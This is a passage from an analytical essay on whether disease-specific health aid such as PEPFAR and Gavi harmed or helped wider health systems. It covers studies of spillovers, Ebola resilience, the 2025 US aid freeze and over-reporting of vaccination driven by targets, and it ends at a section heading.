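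Lee and Izama (2015), in *Aid Externalities*, used difference-in-differences to test critics' claim that PEPFAR had damaged public health systems in Africa. Their results supported the claim, and the damage they found was to newborns. Chagoma and colleagues report that PEPFAR slowed the fall in neonatal mortality (deaths in the first 28 days) by 0.6%. This could mean that countries prevented 994 newborn deaths where they would otherwise have prevented 1,000, which is a negligible difference. It could also mean 0.6 percentage points a year, which would be much more serious because a yearly fall of 2% would become 1.4%. Chagoma and colleagues call the effect small, which fits the first reading better. Lee and Izama suggested several causes, including health workers moving to other jobs within the country and not turning up for work.

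The most alarming figures come from *The Impact of the AIDS Pandemic on Health Services in Africa* (Case and Paxson, 2009), which combined 41 national surveys from 14 African countries, covering children born between 1988 and 2005. It compared regions where HIV had spread widely with regions where it had not. Where the share of adults with HIV rose by 10 percentage points, the share of births with a trained attendant fell by 14 percentage points. Children became almost 30 percentage points less likely to have had polio, measles or DPT (diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus) vaccines.

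The gap between high-HIV and low-HIV regions opened in the mid-1990s, when there was little foreign aid for HIV, so these figures are not good evidence against HIV programmes. Even in 2003, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking HIV drugs. Case and Paxson conclude that aid is unlikely to explain much of the decline. They also did not find that families in high-HIV regions had become poorer, or that mothers with HIV were avoiding clinics. They suspect that the quality of care fell, perhaps because trained staff were lost to the epidemic or moved to HIV work.

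The finding is in some doubt. The surveys had measured HIV only once in each country, so Case and Paxson assumed for their main estimates that HIV prevalence had risen in a straight line from zero in 1980. They got similar results without that assumption. However, FORRT's *The Impact of the AIDS Pandemic on Health Services in Africa*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, records a failed 2020 attempt to reproduce the result with other data. The main estimate from that attempt was positive and statistically insignificant.

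PEPFAR spent most of its money where HIV was most common. If Case and Paxson are right, trends in health services there already differed from those elsewhere before PEPFAR began. Researchers who only use data from 2003 onward could then blame PEPFAR for a decline that the epidemic had started, or credit it with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

### A shortage of nurses

Records from individual clinics are better than national averages at showing how an HIV programme might harm other patients. In 2006, more than half of Zambia's rural health centres had only one qualified member of staff. For *Task sharing in Zambia*, Walsh, Ndubani and colleagues (2010) collected records from clinics and hospitals in the capital, another town and a rural district. Between 2005 and 2007, the number of doctors, nurses and clinical officers (who do some of a doctor's work) in 30 of these facilities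 fell from 610 to 584. Over the same period, the number of people on HIV treatment at the 24 facilities with complete treatment records rose from 21,267 to 44,311.

HIV money did not obviously cause the fall in staff at Zambia's public health service. According to *What impact do Global Health Initiatives have on human resources for antiretroviral treatment roll-out?*, 368 people joined the service in 2006 and 380 left. In 2004, the main causes of such losses were death and resignation. The two biggest HIV funders, PEPFAR and the Global Fund, added to the workload. They paid for courses for existing staff, but up to 2007 they had not paid to hire new health workers or give them their basic training. Limits on the health ministry's budget also fixed its number of posts.

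Existing staff therefore took on HIV patients on top of their other work. In 21 facilities, the share of front-line staff who helped provide HIV treatment rose from 39% to 49%. In the rural district, the median number of family planning clients per nurse rose from 90 to 210 a year. Outpatient visits across the three districts fell by 14%. Walsh and colleagues think this might reflect some crowding out, although one facility in the capital that lost half its visits had a large influence on the figures.

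The same team also asked whether other services grew or shrank in the facilities where HIV care was expanding. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non- HIV priority services in Zambia* reports that facilities with faster growth in HIV treatment usually had faster growth in family planning too. However, the team had complete data for only nine facilities, which is too few to settle the matter, and the relationship arose partly because some facilities lost both HIV and family planning patients. Growth in HIV treatment had no relationship with growth in third doses of the DPT vaccine until the researchers removed two unusual facilities, after which the relationship was strong.

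Their figures on drug supplies are more informative. Half of the facilities that stocked the main malaria drug had run out of it at some point in the previous year, compared with 6% for the main HIV drugs. The researchers had no earlier figures, so it is unclear whether HIV money made the malaria supply worse or just did nothing to improve it. Either way, HIV drugs had a well-run supply chain while malaria drugs had a poor one, much as critics of vertical programmes had feared.

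In a clinic with one nurse, time spent with HIV patients leaves less time for vaccinating children. Funding can change this only if it brings in more nurses.

PEPFAR changed its approach in 2008, when it announced that it would support the training of at least 140,000 new health workers. Its officials later put the number it had trained at 340,000. Gaumer and colleagues cite studies from several countries which suggest that clinicians whom PEPFAR pays for HIV work can spend 30% to 40% of their time on general primary care. If that is typical, a clinic might gain about a third of a nurse's time for other patients from each nurse PEPFAR hires, provided that the nurse would not otherwise have worked in the public health service.

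### Benefits beyond HIV

A 2012 study by Kruk and colleagues, summarised by Gaumer and colleagues, looked at 257 health facilities in eight African countries. Pregnant women without HIV were more likely to give birth in a hospital in areas with more HIV-funded services for patients or more HIV money for buildings and equipment. These women didn't need HIV care, so the result suggests that HIV funding also helped other health services. But donors may have placed HIV services in areas whose hospitals were already attracting more patients.

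Studies of whole countries gave mixed results for years. One early comparison of African countries between 2000 and 2005 looked at 13 measures, including vaccination, life expectancy and sanitation, and found no difference in trends between the countries PEPFAR focused on and the rest. Another study, of 46 African countries from 1995 to 2010, linked PEPFAR to higher rates on three of four vaccination measures, but not to fewer deaths of infants or young children.

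Gaumer and colleagues used a much larger sample, comparing 90 countries that received PEPFAR money with 67 low- and middle-income countries that received none or almost none, from 1990 to 2018. They found large improvements in vaccination, child mortality and maternal mortality, and no sign of harm on any of the seven measures they examined.

A team that included several of the same researchers then extended the analysis to 2022. Kates, Crown and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing PEPFAR’s Health Spillover Effects Beyond HIV*, published the update through KFF, an American health policy organisation. Their main estimates are:

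| Outcome in PEPFAR countries | Average in 2004 | Estimated effect of PEPFAR, 2004–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | 78.9 | 30.0 fewer (38.0%) |
| Maternal deaths, per 100,000 births | 409.8 | 119.1 fewer (29.1%) |
| Deaths from all causes, per 1,000 people | 10.5 | 2.5 fewer (23.4%) |
| Children with three doses of DPT | 78.0% | 8.9 percentage points more |
| Children with the measles vaccine | 77.5% | 7.0 percentage points more |

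There are good reasons to expect some benefit. PEPFAR has spent more than $1 billion a year on health workers, laboratories and other parts of health systems. It opened clinics in places that had few, and it increasingly tried to reach women at pregnancy checks and their children's vaccinations. A mother who comes for an HIV test may have her baby vaccinated on the same visit. It is less clear whether these changes could reduce child mortality by more than a third.

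### Are the benefits too large?

Preventing HIV deaths could not by itself have reduced child and maternal deaths this much. HIV caused 5.1% of the roughly 4 million child deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2003, and 1.6% of the 2.8 million in 2018. Those figures imply that child deaths from HIV fell by about 160,000, or 13% of the total fall in child deaths. HIV also accounted for about 6% of maternal deaths in the region between 2003 and 2009, so preventing all of them would explain only a small part of the estimated 29% reduction. Either PEPFAR's spillovers were several times larger than its direct effect on these deaths, or much of the improvement had other causes.

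One likely cause is that the PEPFAR countries were catching up. In 2004, average life expectancy was 61.1 years in the countries that received PEPFAR money and 71.1 in the comparison countries (Gaumer, Luan and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing the impact of the president's emergency plan for AIDS relief*). Secondary school enrolment was 53%, compared with 80%, and 3.0% of adults had HIV, compared with 0.2%. A country where many children die from preventable causes can reduce child mortality by far more deaths per 1,000 than one where few do.

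The charts that Kates and colleagues published give a sense of how much this matters:

| | PEPFAR countries | Comparison countries |
|---|---|---|
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1990 to 2022 | about 115 to 40 (down 75, or 65%) | about 45 to 18 (down 27, or 60%) |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births, 2000 to 2022 | about 460 to 210 (down 250, or 54%) | about 110 to 60 (down 50, or 45%) |

Child mortality fell at similar percentage rates in the two sets of countries, but this form of difference-in-differences compares the falls in deaths per 1,000 births. Suppose mortality had fallen by a constant percentage every year in each set of countries, both before and after PEPFAR began. By a rough calculation from the chart figures, the method would still produce an estimate of about 23 deaths prevented per 1,000 births over the years that Gaumer and colleagues studied. They estimated 27. Kates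 and colleagues give 2002 as the start of their "before" period, and the same calculation with their dates yields about 14 deaths, compared with their estimate of 30.

Catching up could therefore explain much of the estimated effect, but perhaps not all of it. The decline in the PEPFAR countries sped up from about 2.7% a year before 2004 to about 3.7% afterwards. Gaumer and colleagues also repeated their analysis with logarithms, which compare percentage changes and so largely avoid the problem, and they report effects with much the same direction and statistical significance. This is evidence of a benefit, though not necessarily one of 38%.

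The vaccination data have a similar problem. DPT coverage in the comparison countries had already reached about 90% by 2004 and then stayed there, while coverage in the PEPFAR countries was 78% and had much more room to improve.

If PEPFAR caused the improvements, they should be much smaller in countries where it spent almost nothing. Between 2004 and 2018, the 30 recipients with the least PEPFAR funding got about 22 cents per person in total, while the 30 with the most got about $43. Yet Gaumer and colleagues' main estimate for DPT vaccination is a gain of 10.1 points in the least-funded countries and 9.4 in the best-funded. The estimated reduction in child mortality was about 30% in the least-funded countries and 40% in the best-funded. It is very hard to see how 22 cents per person could prevent nearly a third of child deaths.

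The fall in anaemia among women looks more like a real effect of PEPFAR. The share with anaemia fell by about two percentage points in the best-funded countries, relative to the comparison countries, and hardly at all in the least-funded ones. This is much smaller than the headline reductions in child and maternal deaths.

Other programmes may account for some of the rest. Gavi, the Global Fund and a separate American malaria initiative all expanded during the same years, and vaccines and mosquito nets prevent child deaths directly. A study of the malaria initiative in 19 African countries, cited by Gaumer and colleagues, linked it to lower child mortality but found no significant effect of PEPFAR. In Gaumer and colleagues' own analysis of deaths from all causes, the estimated effect of PEPFAR halved, from 2.2 to 1.1 deaths per 1,000 people, when they controlled for yearly health spending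 by other donors and by the countries themselves. They advise caution about the lower figure because PEPFAR might have influenced that spending. The lower estimate also covered fewer years, which may explain some of the difference.

The parallel-trends tests are inconclusive. When Gaumer and colleagues treated 2004 as the start of PEPFAR in every country, the recipients and the comparison countries passed the tests for every outcome. But such a test can miss a difference because countries vary so much. According to the charts, child mortality in the PEPFAR countries fell by about 36 deaths per 1,000 births between 1990 and 2004, more than it fell in the comparison countries over the entire 32 years.

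PEPFAR didn't start everywhere in 2004, so the researchers also ran a "staggered" version of the analysis that used the year each country joined. The assumption failed for maternal mortality in every set of countries they examined. For child mortality and most vaccines, it held only in the best-funded countries and in those that had to draw up yearly plans with PEPFAR. The estimated reduction in child mortality in the best-funded countries was still 38 deaths per 1,000 births. These countries also started furthest behind, with a life expectancy of 55.

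Gaumer and colleagues also gave every recipient a random false start date, earlier than its real one, and repeated this 500 times. On average they found almost no effect, as expected if PEPFAR caused the improvements. This counts against the idea that recipients were simply catching up. But because the false dates fall before PEPFAR began, the test can't rule out help from other programmes that started at the same time.

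KFF's *Assessing PEPFAR's Economic and Educational Spillover Effects* describes an earlier analysis that linked PEPFAR to faster growth in income per person and fewer children out of school. Healthier parents may well earn more and keep their children in school. But if the countries that received PEPFAR money were catching up in general, we would also expect them to do better in areas far from its work.

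### Why the studies disagree

PEPFAR's early programmes were mostly separate HIV services, and it later began training staff and supporting shared services, but this change can't reconcile the evidence of harm with the evidence of benefit. Lee and Izama's evidence of harm covers 2003 to 2009, and Grépin's ends in 2010, yet Kates and colleagues found the largest gains in the same early period. Of the 38% reduction in child mortality they found, 22 points came between 2004 and 2008 and only 3 between 2019 and 2022. They suggest that the rapid growth in funding at the start explains this pattern.

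The choice of countries matters more. Grépin studied Africa, as did Lee and Izama, and health workers there were often very scarce. Gaumer and colleagues averaged over recipients worldwide, which can hide harm in the countries with the fewest nurses. But the study of 46 African countries found mostly favourable results for vaccination in a period overlapping Grépin's, so some of the disagreement must come from the methods or the data.

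The outcomes also differ. Neonatal deaths depend heavily on whether a skilled person attends the birth. Deaths before age five also depend on vaccines, mosquito nets and clean water, which can reach children even if the local clinic is short of staff. PEPFAR may therefore have slightly slowed progress on newborn deaths while overall child mortality fell quickly.

Chagoma and colleagues reviewed 61 studies that credibly tried to estimate how aid affects health in poorer countries, rating 22 as high quality, 25 as moderate and 14 as low. Of the 18 high-quality studies that compared countries, 13 found that aid improved health, four found no effect and one found a benefit only in well-governed countries. Chagoma and colleagues conclude that health aid generally works but that its effects are mostly small, which gives some further reason to doubt that spillovers reduced child mortality by 38%.

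Most of those studies tested whether aid improved health, not whether money for one disease harmed patients with another. On the latter question, Chagoma and colleagues rely mainly on Lee and Izama's study, which they rated as having a low risk of bias. Their search ended in March 2022, so they could not weigh Lee and Izama's findings against the larger study by Gaumer and colleagues. They also warn that journals may favour positive findings and that studies of averages can miss local harm. For example, if a rural clinic stopped vaccinating on Tuesdays because its nurse was running an HIV session, the national vaccination rate would barely change.

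Several results in the review suggest that staff and the way donors deliver aid matter more than whether the aid targets a single disease. In one study, the number of doctors affected infant deaths but health aid did not. In another, HIV aid reduced child mortality when it went through government systems and had no effect when it bypassed them. However, the evidence on delivery conflicts. A study of 58 countries found that aid through non-governmental organisations reduced infant mortality while official aid did not.

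Only one study in the review directly compared the effects of vertical and horizontal aid on the same illnesses, in this case noncommunicable diseases. Aid earmarked for these diseases quickly reduced deaths and illness, while aid for general health services had no visible effect at first but later improved risk factors such as high blood pressure. A donor who judged both after two or three years would have concluded that only the earmarked aid worked.

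## What happened to health systems when a new crisis came or the money stopped?

Even a longer study might miss neglect of the shared system. A country can vaccinate children and treat HIV for ten years without needing a laboratory that can identify an unfamiliar virus, so PEPFAR's favourable average effects could be real even if no such laboratory existed. The claim that donors neglected the shared system is largely about resilience, meaning a health system's ability to handle a shock while continuing its usual care. A new disease tests whether one programme's staff and equipment can be used for something else, and a funding cut shows whether they remain when the donor's money stops.

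### Ebola in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone

By January 2014, Ebola had spread to health workers in the Guinean town of Guéckédou, but the health ministry did not hear of it until March (McPake, Witter and colleagues, 2015, *Ebola in the context of conflict affected states and health systems*). The virus then spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. *The Ebola response in West Africa* (DuBois, Wake and colleagues, 2015) puts the toll at more than 27,000 infections and 11,000 deaths.

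In a 2015 article for PBS, the international relations scholar Sophie Harman counted more than $1.7 billion in health aid to these countries between 2002 and 2013. Nearly 70% of it was for vertical programmes or otherwise restricted. Less than 8% was for training doctors and nurses ($20 million), repairing hospitals and clinics ($24 million) and infectious disease control ($87 million) combined. In Sierra Leone alone, donors spent nearly $120 million on a parallel system for HIV, and Harman writes that its clinics played no part in fighting Ebola. Her figures show what donors intended the money for, because it is almost impossible to trace how recipients spent it.

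The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends at least one doctor, nurse or midwife for every 439 people, but Guinea had one for every 1,597, Liberia one for every 3,472 and Sierra Leone one for every 5,319. Some major hospitals also lacked gloves. In September 2014, health centres in Liberia had none while 60,000 pairs sat in a central warehouse. By the following May, 881 health workers in the three countries had caught Ebola and 512 had died, which worsened the staff shortage.

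Vertical programmes also suffered when the wider health system failed, and money for HIV did not protect HIV patients. In Sierra Leone, 80% of the clinics for pregnant women with HIV closed, according to the World Economic Forum's *A long-term plan for the resources used to fight Ebola* (2015).

The critics' best evidence comes from Liberia's system for detecting outbreaks. In 2004 Liberia adopted a plan to monitor all priority diseases together. Nyenswah, Skrip and colleagues (2023), in *Documenting the development, adoption and pre-ebola implementation of Liberia’s integrated disease surveillance*, interviewed 29 people who had worked on it. One officer recalled that the only part that worked was the search for acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden weakness of the limbs that can be a sign of polio. WHO paid officers' expenses for reporting diseases that vaccines prevent, such as polio and measles,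 but not for others, and officers did the paid work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

But polio money also bought motorcycles and supported officers outside the polio network, so without it Liberia might have had no working surveillance. When officials went to investigate the first suspected Ebola cases, their old ambulance broke down several times, and they had to take the samples to Guinea for testing. Nyenswah and colleagues list vertical programmes as one of nine barriers, alongside war, lack of money and unpaid staff. The interviews took place at least seven years after the outbreak began, and the lead author had played a key role in Liberia's health sector.

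### Was it war, poverty or vertical aid?

War had destroyed much of what donors might have built on. Liberia had 550 working health facilities before its civil war and 354 when the war ended in 2003. In Sierra Leone, only 16% of health centres were operating. Both countries were also very poor. DuBois and colleagues report that the government spent $16 per person a year on health in Liberia, $14 in Sierra Leone and $9 in Guinea, while WHO puts the cost of a minimum package of care at $86.

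Dividing the aid differently could not have closed that gap. The three countries had roughly 20 million people, so $1.7 billion over 12 years comes to about $7 per person per year. Even if donors had spent all of it on shared services, the total would have been far below $86. Other factors may also have contributed. LSHTM's *IMF lending undermined healthcare provision in Ebola-stricken West Africa* reports on researchers who blame the conditions attached to International Monetary Fund loans.

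However, a country can detect and contain an outbreak without a fully developed health system. Uganda contained Ebola in 2000, despite a rebellion in the district where it appeared. The virus infected 425 people and killed 224, but the authorities had it under control about three months after the health ministry first heard of it. McPake and colleagues attribute this partly to national institutions in the centre of the country, which recent fighting had spared, and to a well-equipped mission hospital near the outbreak. Sierra Leone's war had damaged the whole country, so Uganda's success does not rule out war as an explanation for what happened there. McPake and colleagues also suggest that Uganda's experience with AIDS helped it respond to Ebola, because a policy of speaking openly about AIDS had taught officials not to hide a health emergency.

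Heavy spending on a single disease also doesn't always leave a country short of staff. Shiffman had found that HIV funding in Rwanda far exceeded the government's health budget. Yet Jim Kim, then president of the World Bank, claimed that Rwanda would have controlled the outbreak because it had 55,000 health workers for about 12 million people, though nobody can test that claim.

Money for preparedness can fail too. After a cholera outbreak in 2012, Sierra Leone drew up a comprehensive plan for epidemics, but attempts to use it against Ebola failed. War and poverty probably explain most of these health systems' weakness. Vertical (disease-specific) aid explains better than they do why polio surveillance was the part of Liberia's system that worked.

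### How polio staff helped Nigeria

On 20 July 2014, a traveller from Liberia collapsed at the airport in Lagos, a city of 21 million people. Doctors at a private hospital first treated him for malaria, then suspected Ebola and isolated him. On 23 July, the day he was diagnosed, staff from Nigeria's national polio emergency centre went to Lagos to set up a similar centre for Ebola. Nigeria had 20 cases and eight deaths (Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues, 2014, *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*). WHO declared the country free of the disease on 20 October.

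The polio centre was less than two years old. *The Public Health Legacy of Polio Eradication in Africa* explains that before then, government departments, United Nations agencies and charities had each run their part of the polio campaign in relative isolation. The centre put them in one place under government leadership. The government chose the polio centre's deputy manager to run the Ebola centre, based on competence and experience of managing emergencies rather than rank.

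Polio staff also did much of the technical work of finding everyone who had met a patient and checking them for symptoms for 21 days. *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola Virus* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) describes how the teams recorded these checks on mobile phones, a method adapted from one used to track vaccination teams in northern Nigeria. Staff who had persuaded reluctant families to give samples for polio tests used the same skills with people who feared an Ebola diagnosis. The teams made about 18,500 in-person visits and lost track of only one of 892 contacts.

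Much of this capacity was reusable because, unlike a stock of polio vaccine, it was not specific to polio. People who can search a district for unreported cases, and manage the data and vehicles this requires, are useful against many infections. Managers could also move staff quickly. WHO assigned all five of its polio staff in Lagos State to Ebola, along with four of the eight in Rivers State, where the virus had spread, and 25 from elsewhere in Nigeria. It mattered that these people were already employed, because money for the response arrived slowly.

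Liberia had polio surveillance too, but it had no emergency centre and only one motorcycle per county. Nigeria's polio programme was stronger partly because Nigeria was one of the last three countries where polio was endemic, so the global campaign had built emergency centres there.

Besides its polio staff, Nigeria had the advantage of a national public health institute, a laboratory in Lagos that could confirm Ebola, and a state government that could pay for the first steps. Its outbreak also began with one known traveller, whereas the virus had spread unnoticed in Guinea for months. Mali and Senegal contained Ebola too, though neither was among the countries where the polio campaign had first built such centres. The account by Vaz and colleagues was written mostly by staff of WHO, which had taken part in the response, so they were partly assessing their own work. Polio staff very likely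 made the response faster, but we can't tell how many cases they prevented.

### When American money stopped

On 24 January 2025, the US government ordered its foreign aid programmes to stop work, including PEPFAR. A waiver soon allowed some HIV treatment and testing to resume, but the government cancelled many contracts and dissolved USAID, one of the two main agencies that ran PEPFAR. Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze on HIV Service*, compared PEPFAR's records for 2024 and 2025 from 31,628 clinics and community sites:

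| | All sites | Facilities that reported every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| People on HIV treatment (July to September) | −1% | +0.3% |
| People starting treatment | −24% | −16% |
| HIV tests | −18% | −6% |
| New HIV diagnoses | −25% | −13% |
| People starting preventive drugs | −33% | −27% |

The true changes probably lie between the two columns. PEPFAR's data don't distinguish a clinic that did no tests from one that sent no report, so the first column may exaggerate the declines. The second column leaves out clinics that closed.

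The number of people on treatment is a poor guide to resilience in the first year. In the quarter before the freeze, half of PEPFAR's patients received six months of medicine at their latest visit, and another 36% received three to five months. Many could therefore have missed months of normal service without running out. Averages can also hide local shortages. *A snapshot of how U.S. funding cuts impacted HIV care* (Sedlander, Lawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients and health workers in one Kenyan county described immediate and severe rationing of HIV drugs.

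Testing by community services, outside clinics, fell by 42%. These services carried out 15% of all tests in 2024 but accounted for 35% of the overall decline in testing. PEPFAR also lost 24% of its front-line health workers, mostly community staff.

Weekly records from four countries give a closer view of the first two months. Saito, Farahani and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Stop‐Work orders on HIV testing, treatment and programmes for prevention*, studied 165 facilities that received PEPFAR money through the other main agency, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A court order let these facilities resume work after less than three weeks. The changes below are relative to the period from October 2024 to 23 January 2025:

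| | Tests during the stoppage | Tests after work resumed | Treatment starts after work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | −11% | +2% | −16% |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | −6% | −33% | −32% |
| South Sudan | +8% | −2% | −8% |
| Zambia | −30% | −35% | −17% |

In Congo and Zambia, testing fell further after the facilities got their money back, partly because separate community programmes that had relied on USAID were no longer testing people and referring them for treatment. In Congo, a rebel advance and lockdowns probably contributed as well. The South Sudanese facilities had not depended on USAID's community programmes, and they had stored extra supplies because staff expected unrest around an election. Government funding doesn't explain why they held up, since the facilities in all four countries depended on donors. Saito and colleagues chose facilities for convenience and had no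 unaffected clinics for comparison.

### Government services and parallel ones

South Africa offers a better comparison, because the government and donors paid for different work in the same clinics. According to *U.S. Funding Cuts and Health System Challenges in Community-Based HIV Programmes*, the government financed 86% of HIV drug treatment, while PEPFAR covered half of all spending on prevention. In *Effects of global HIV funding shifts on donor-supported staffing and HIV service*, Kachingwe, Shumba and colleagues followed 24 public clinics from October 2024 to December 2025. The number of people on treatment and the success of their treatment stayed largely stable. HIV tests, condom distribution and treatment starts fell sharply and then partly recovered.

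Donor-funded staff had mainly provided outreach and searched for patients who had stopped coming. Nurses took over some of the searching, but gaps remained at the end of 2025. Donor-funded staff had also given some treatment, and government staff took over that work, which increased their workload. So treatment may have survived partly because officials prioritized it, regardless of who had been providing it.

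Patients of fully separate clinics did worse. *Enhancing integration for greater sustainability of HIV, TB and malaria responses* reports that monitors followed 1,193 people from groups at high risk of HIV after USAID-funded clinics in South Africa closed. Within eight weeks, the monitors had linked only 277 of them to other care. Another 298 said they preferred private clinics, and 78 refused a referral.

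Comparisons across countries are less helpful. Brazier, Duda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response*, surveyed 76 clinics and programmes in 32 countries. HIV services were disrupted at 52% of those in countries with PEPFAR support and 11% of those elsewhere, but the 11% was a single clinic. The researchers also didn't ask who paid for each service, so the survey measures exposure to the cuts rather than the merits of government provision.

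More notice would not necessarily have saved the parallel services. PEPFAR began a planned withdrawal from parts of Kenya and Uganda in 2015, expecting the governments to take over. Among Ugandan facilities that had offered outreach, 52% of those that lost support stopped it, compared with 4% of those that kept support. In Kenya the figures were 39% and 36%, perhaps because PEPFAR had also made community work a lower priority in the areas it continued to support. Qiu, Paina and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring perceived effects from loss of PEPFAR support for outreach*, note that African governments had rarely included donors' outreach in their own budgets.

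The best predictor of whether a service survives therefore seems to be whether a government already pays for it and employs its staff. Stocks of medicine can keep a service running for a while, and officials may rescue one they consider essential. A programme's ability to respond to a new crisis depends more on having staff with general skills and a manager with the authority to reassign them. A programme can have one strength without the other. Nigeria's polio staff were very useful against Ebola, but many worked for international agencies and might have lost their jobs in a sudden aid cut. South Africa's HIV treatment survived such a cut, but we can infer little from that about how its staff would handle an unfamiliar virus.

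The same could be true of an AI testing institute. Its engineers would probably be useful against an unexpected problem even if its virology test questions were not, but the team's survival would depend on who paid its salaries.

Reassigning people also takes them away from their old work. In Liberia in 2014, health workers had to leave a campaign to distribute mosquito nets because they were needed for the Ebola response.

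## Did targets distort what health programmes did and reported?

A target can harm the work it is meant to improve. Clinic staff who have to meet one may report results they didn't achieve, or focus on whatever counts towards it. Donors may come to treat meeting the target as the goal. False reports are easiest to detect in vaccination, because there are two separate counts. Health ministries add up the doses that clinics report, and survey teams visit households to ask which vaccines the children have had.

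### Twenty dollars a child

In 2000, Gavi began offering low-income countries $20 for each additional child who received a third dose of DPT vaccine. It relied on the countries' own reports, much as the public relies on AI companies' reports of their own tests. Clinic staff supplied the figures, district and regional offices added them up, and people at every level had a reason to make the total look good.

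Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation*, compared official figures for 193 countries with household surveys from 1986 to 2006:

| | Official figures | Household surveys |
|---|---|---|
| World coverage when Gavi began | 81% | 69% |
| World coverage in 2006 | 90% | 74% |
| Additional children vaccinated in the 51 paid countries | 13.9 million | 7.4 million |
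| Payment | $290 million (actual) | $150 million (what the surveys would justify) |

If the surveys are right, Gavi paid about $39 for each additional child, almost twice the agreed price. The exaggeration varied widely between countries. The University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), a press release about the study, reports that six of the 51 countries overstated their progress about fourfold and ten others overstated it more than twofold. Eight countries understated their progress. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was almost 100%, while survey estimates were closer to 50%.

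The Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (2008) points out that surveys also make mistakes, because mothers forget doses, and that clinics sometimes vaccinate the same child twice, so the truth probably lies between the two counts. But forgotten doses are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the surveys would have had to miss 47% of the additional children for the official figures to be right.

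It is harder to tell how much of the exaggeration the payments caused. Official world coverage was already 12 points above the survey figure when Gavi began, and the gap was 16 points in 2006. Most of the gap therefore came from something else, although these are world averages and only 51 countries received payments. Lim and colleagues also found large gaps during the Universal Childhood Immunisation campaign of the 1980s, before Gavi existed. But the payments were still associated with a wider gap after their statistical model allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected every country in a given year. Lim said nobody knew exactly why, but he suggested poor record-keeping and pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets.

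Measles vaccination provides a better test because, unlike DPT vaccination, it earned countries no payments. Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, studied whether African governments exaggerated vaccination coverage more once the DPT payments began. A Center for Global Development working group summarises their result: official DPT coverage rose relative to survey coverage after 2000, but official measles coverage did not. An outdated census or a clinic that files no reports should distort the figures for both vaccines, so the difference suggests that the payments caused it. However, families' survey answers are less reliable for vaccines that need several doses, such as DPT. If families had become worse at keeping vaccination cards, the DPT figures could have diverged without any extra misreporting.

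The effect was modest. In the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, Sandefur and Glassman estimate that it inflated reported coverage by 5% across 41 African countries, which would turn a true 70% into about 73.5%. The working group adds that payments may not explain most of the errors in official vaccination data.

This kind of exaggeration can also happen without foreign donors. Sandefur and Glassman found that after African governments abolished primary school fees and began to fund schools by their number of pupils, schools exaggerated their enrolment to those governments. Official enrolment was 2.4 percentage points above survey estimates before the change, and the gap then grew by roughly 10 points.

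A later study, Dolan and MacNeil's *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* (2017), found that official figures exaggerated DPT coverage about as much as coverage of other vaccines. Across 71 surveys covering 2009 to 2013, the median gap between official and survey coverage was 27 percentage points for the third DPT dose and between 26 and 30 for the other vaccines. The gaps are so large partly because the study accepted only vaccinations recorded on a card. It had no data from before the payments began, so it couldn't test whether they had made the DPT figures worse. Gavi had closed the scheme by 2014, and any extra exaggeration may already have faded. The gaps for the other vaccines do confirm that official figures can be badly wrong without a payment for each child.

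The payments probably worsened over-reporting that already existed. Some of the progress was real, though. Coverage measured by surveys rose from 70% to 74% between 2000 and 2006, slightly faster than in the 1990s, when it rose five points in ten years.

### Services that earned nothing

Gavi paid governments. Payment-for-performance schemes pay clinics or health workers for a measurable action or for reaching a set target, which makes it easier to study how people divide their time. *Paying for performance to improve the delivery of health interventions* (Diaconu, Falconer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 59 studies from 25 low- and middle-income countries. The schemes rewarded about 8 to 12 measures on average, most often in care for mothers and children, and usually paid between 50 cents and $10 for each.

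If services compete for the same staff, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that the ones without a reward will suffer. Compared with clinics that carried on as usual, Diaconu and colleagues found these effects where the schemes did not reward the outcome:

| Outcome without a reward | Likely effect | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Child deaths | Up to 1% fewer | Moderate |
| Children with anaemia | About 5% fewer | Moderate |
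| General quality-of-care scores | Lower | Moderate |
| Use of care after birth | Slightly lower | Moderate |
| Antenatal visits and births in clinics | Little or no change | Low |
| Outpatient visits | Unclear | Low |

They conclude that payment for performance may have few or no distorting effects on other services, although few studies looked for them. Critics of targets would expect much more harm. The main exception is general quality of care, which probably got worse where schemes didn't reward it and may have improved where they did.

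The incentives may have been too weak to do much damage. Most studies that compared bonuses with salaries put the bonuses at about 10% of annual pay. The rewarded services didn't clearly improve either. More people had HIV tests, but fewer may have received HIV drugs, and the evidence was mixed for antenatal care and vaccination, two of the most common targets. If the bonuses had little effect on the services they rewarded, they probably didn't draw many staff away from other services.

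Extra money could also have hidden some harm. In 85% of the studies, the payments came on top of normal wages or funding, so a clinic might have bought equipment that helped every patient while its staff spent less time on unrewarded services. To separate these effects, researchers need to give other clinics similar sums without conditions, which is the best available test of the critics' claim. Seventeen studies compared payment for performance with another kind of support, usually extra funding of this sort. They found little or no difference in the use of unrewarded services, but the evidence was sparse and none of them reported on distorting effects.

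Case studies are less favourable. *An Exploration of the Unintended Consequences of Performance-Based Financing*, a study of six clinics in Burkina Faso, concludes that most of the unintended consequences were undesirable and could put the scheme at risk. Diaconu and colleagues left out qualitative studies like this one. Researchers who look closely for side effects in six clinics will probably find some, but they can't tell how common or large they are across a country.

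Measurement can take up a large share of a scheme's money. In one Tanzanian scheme, 37% of the costs went on producing data, 28% on management and only 22% on bonuses. In a Philippine scheme, 52% went on bonuses.

### The work of counting

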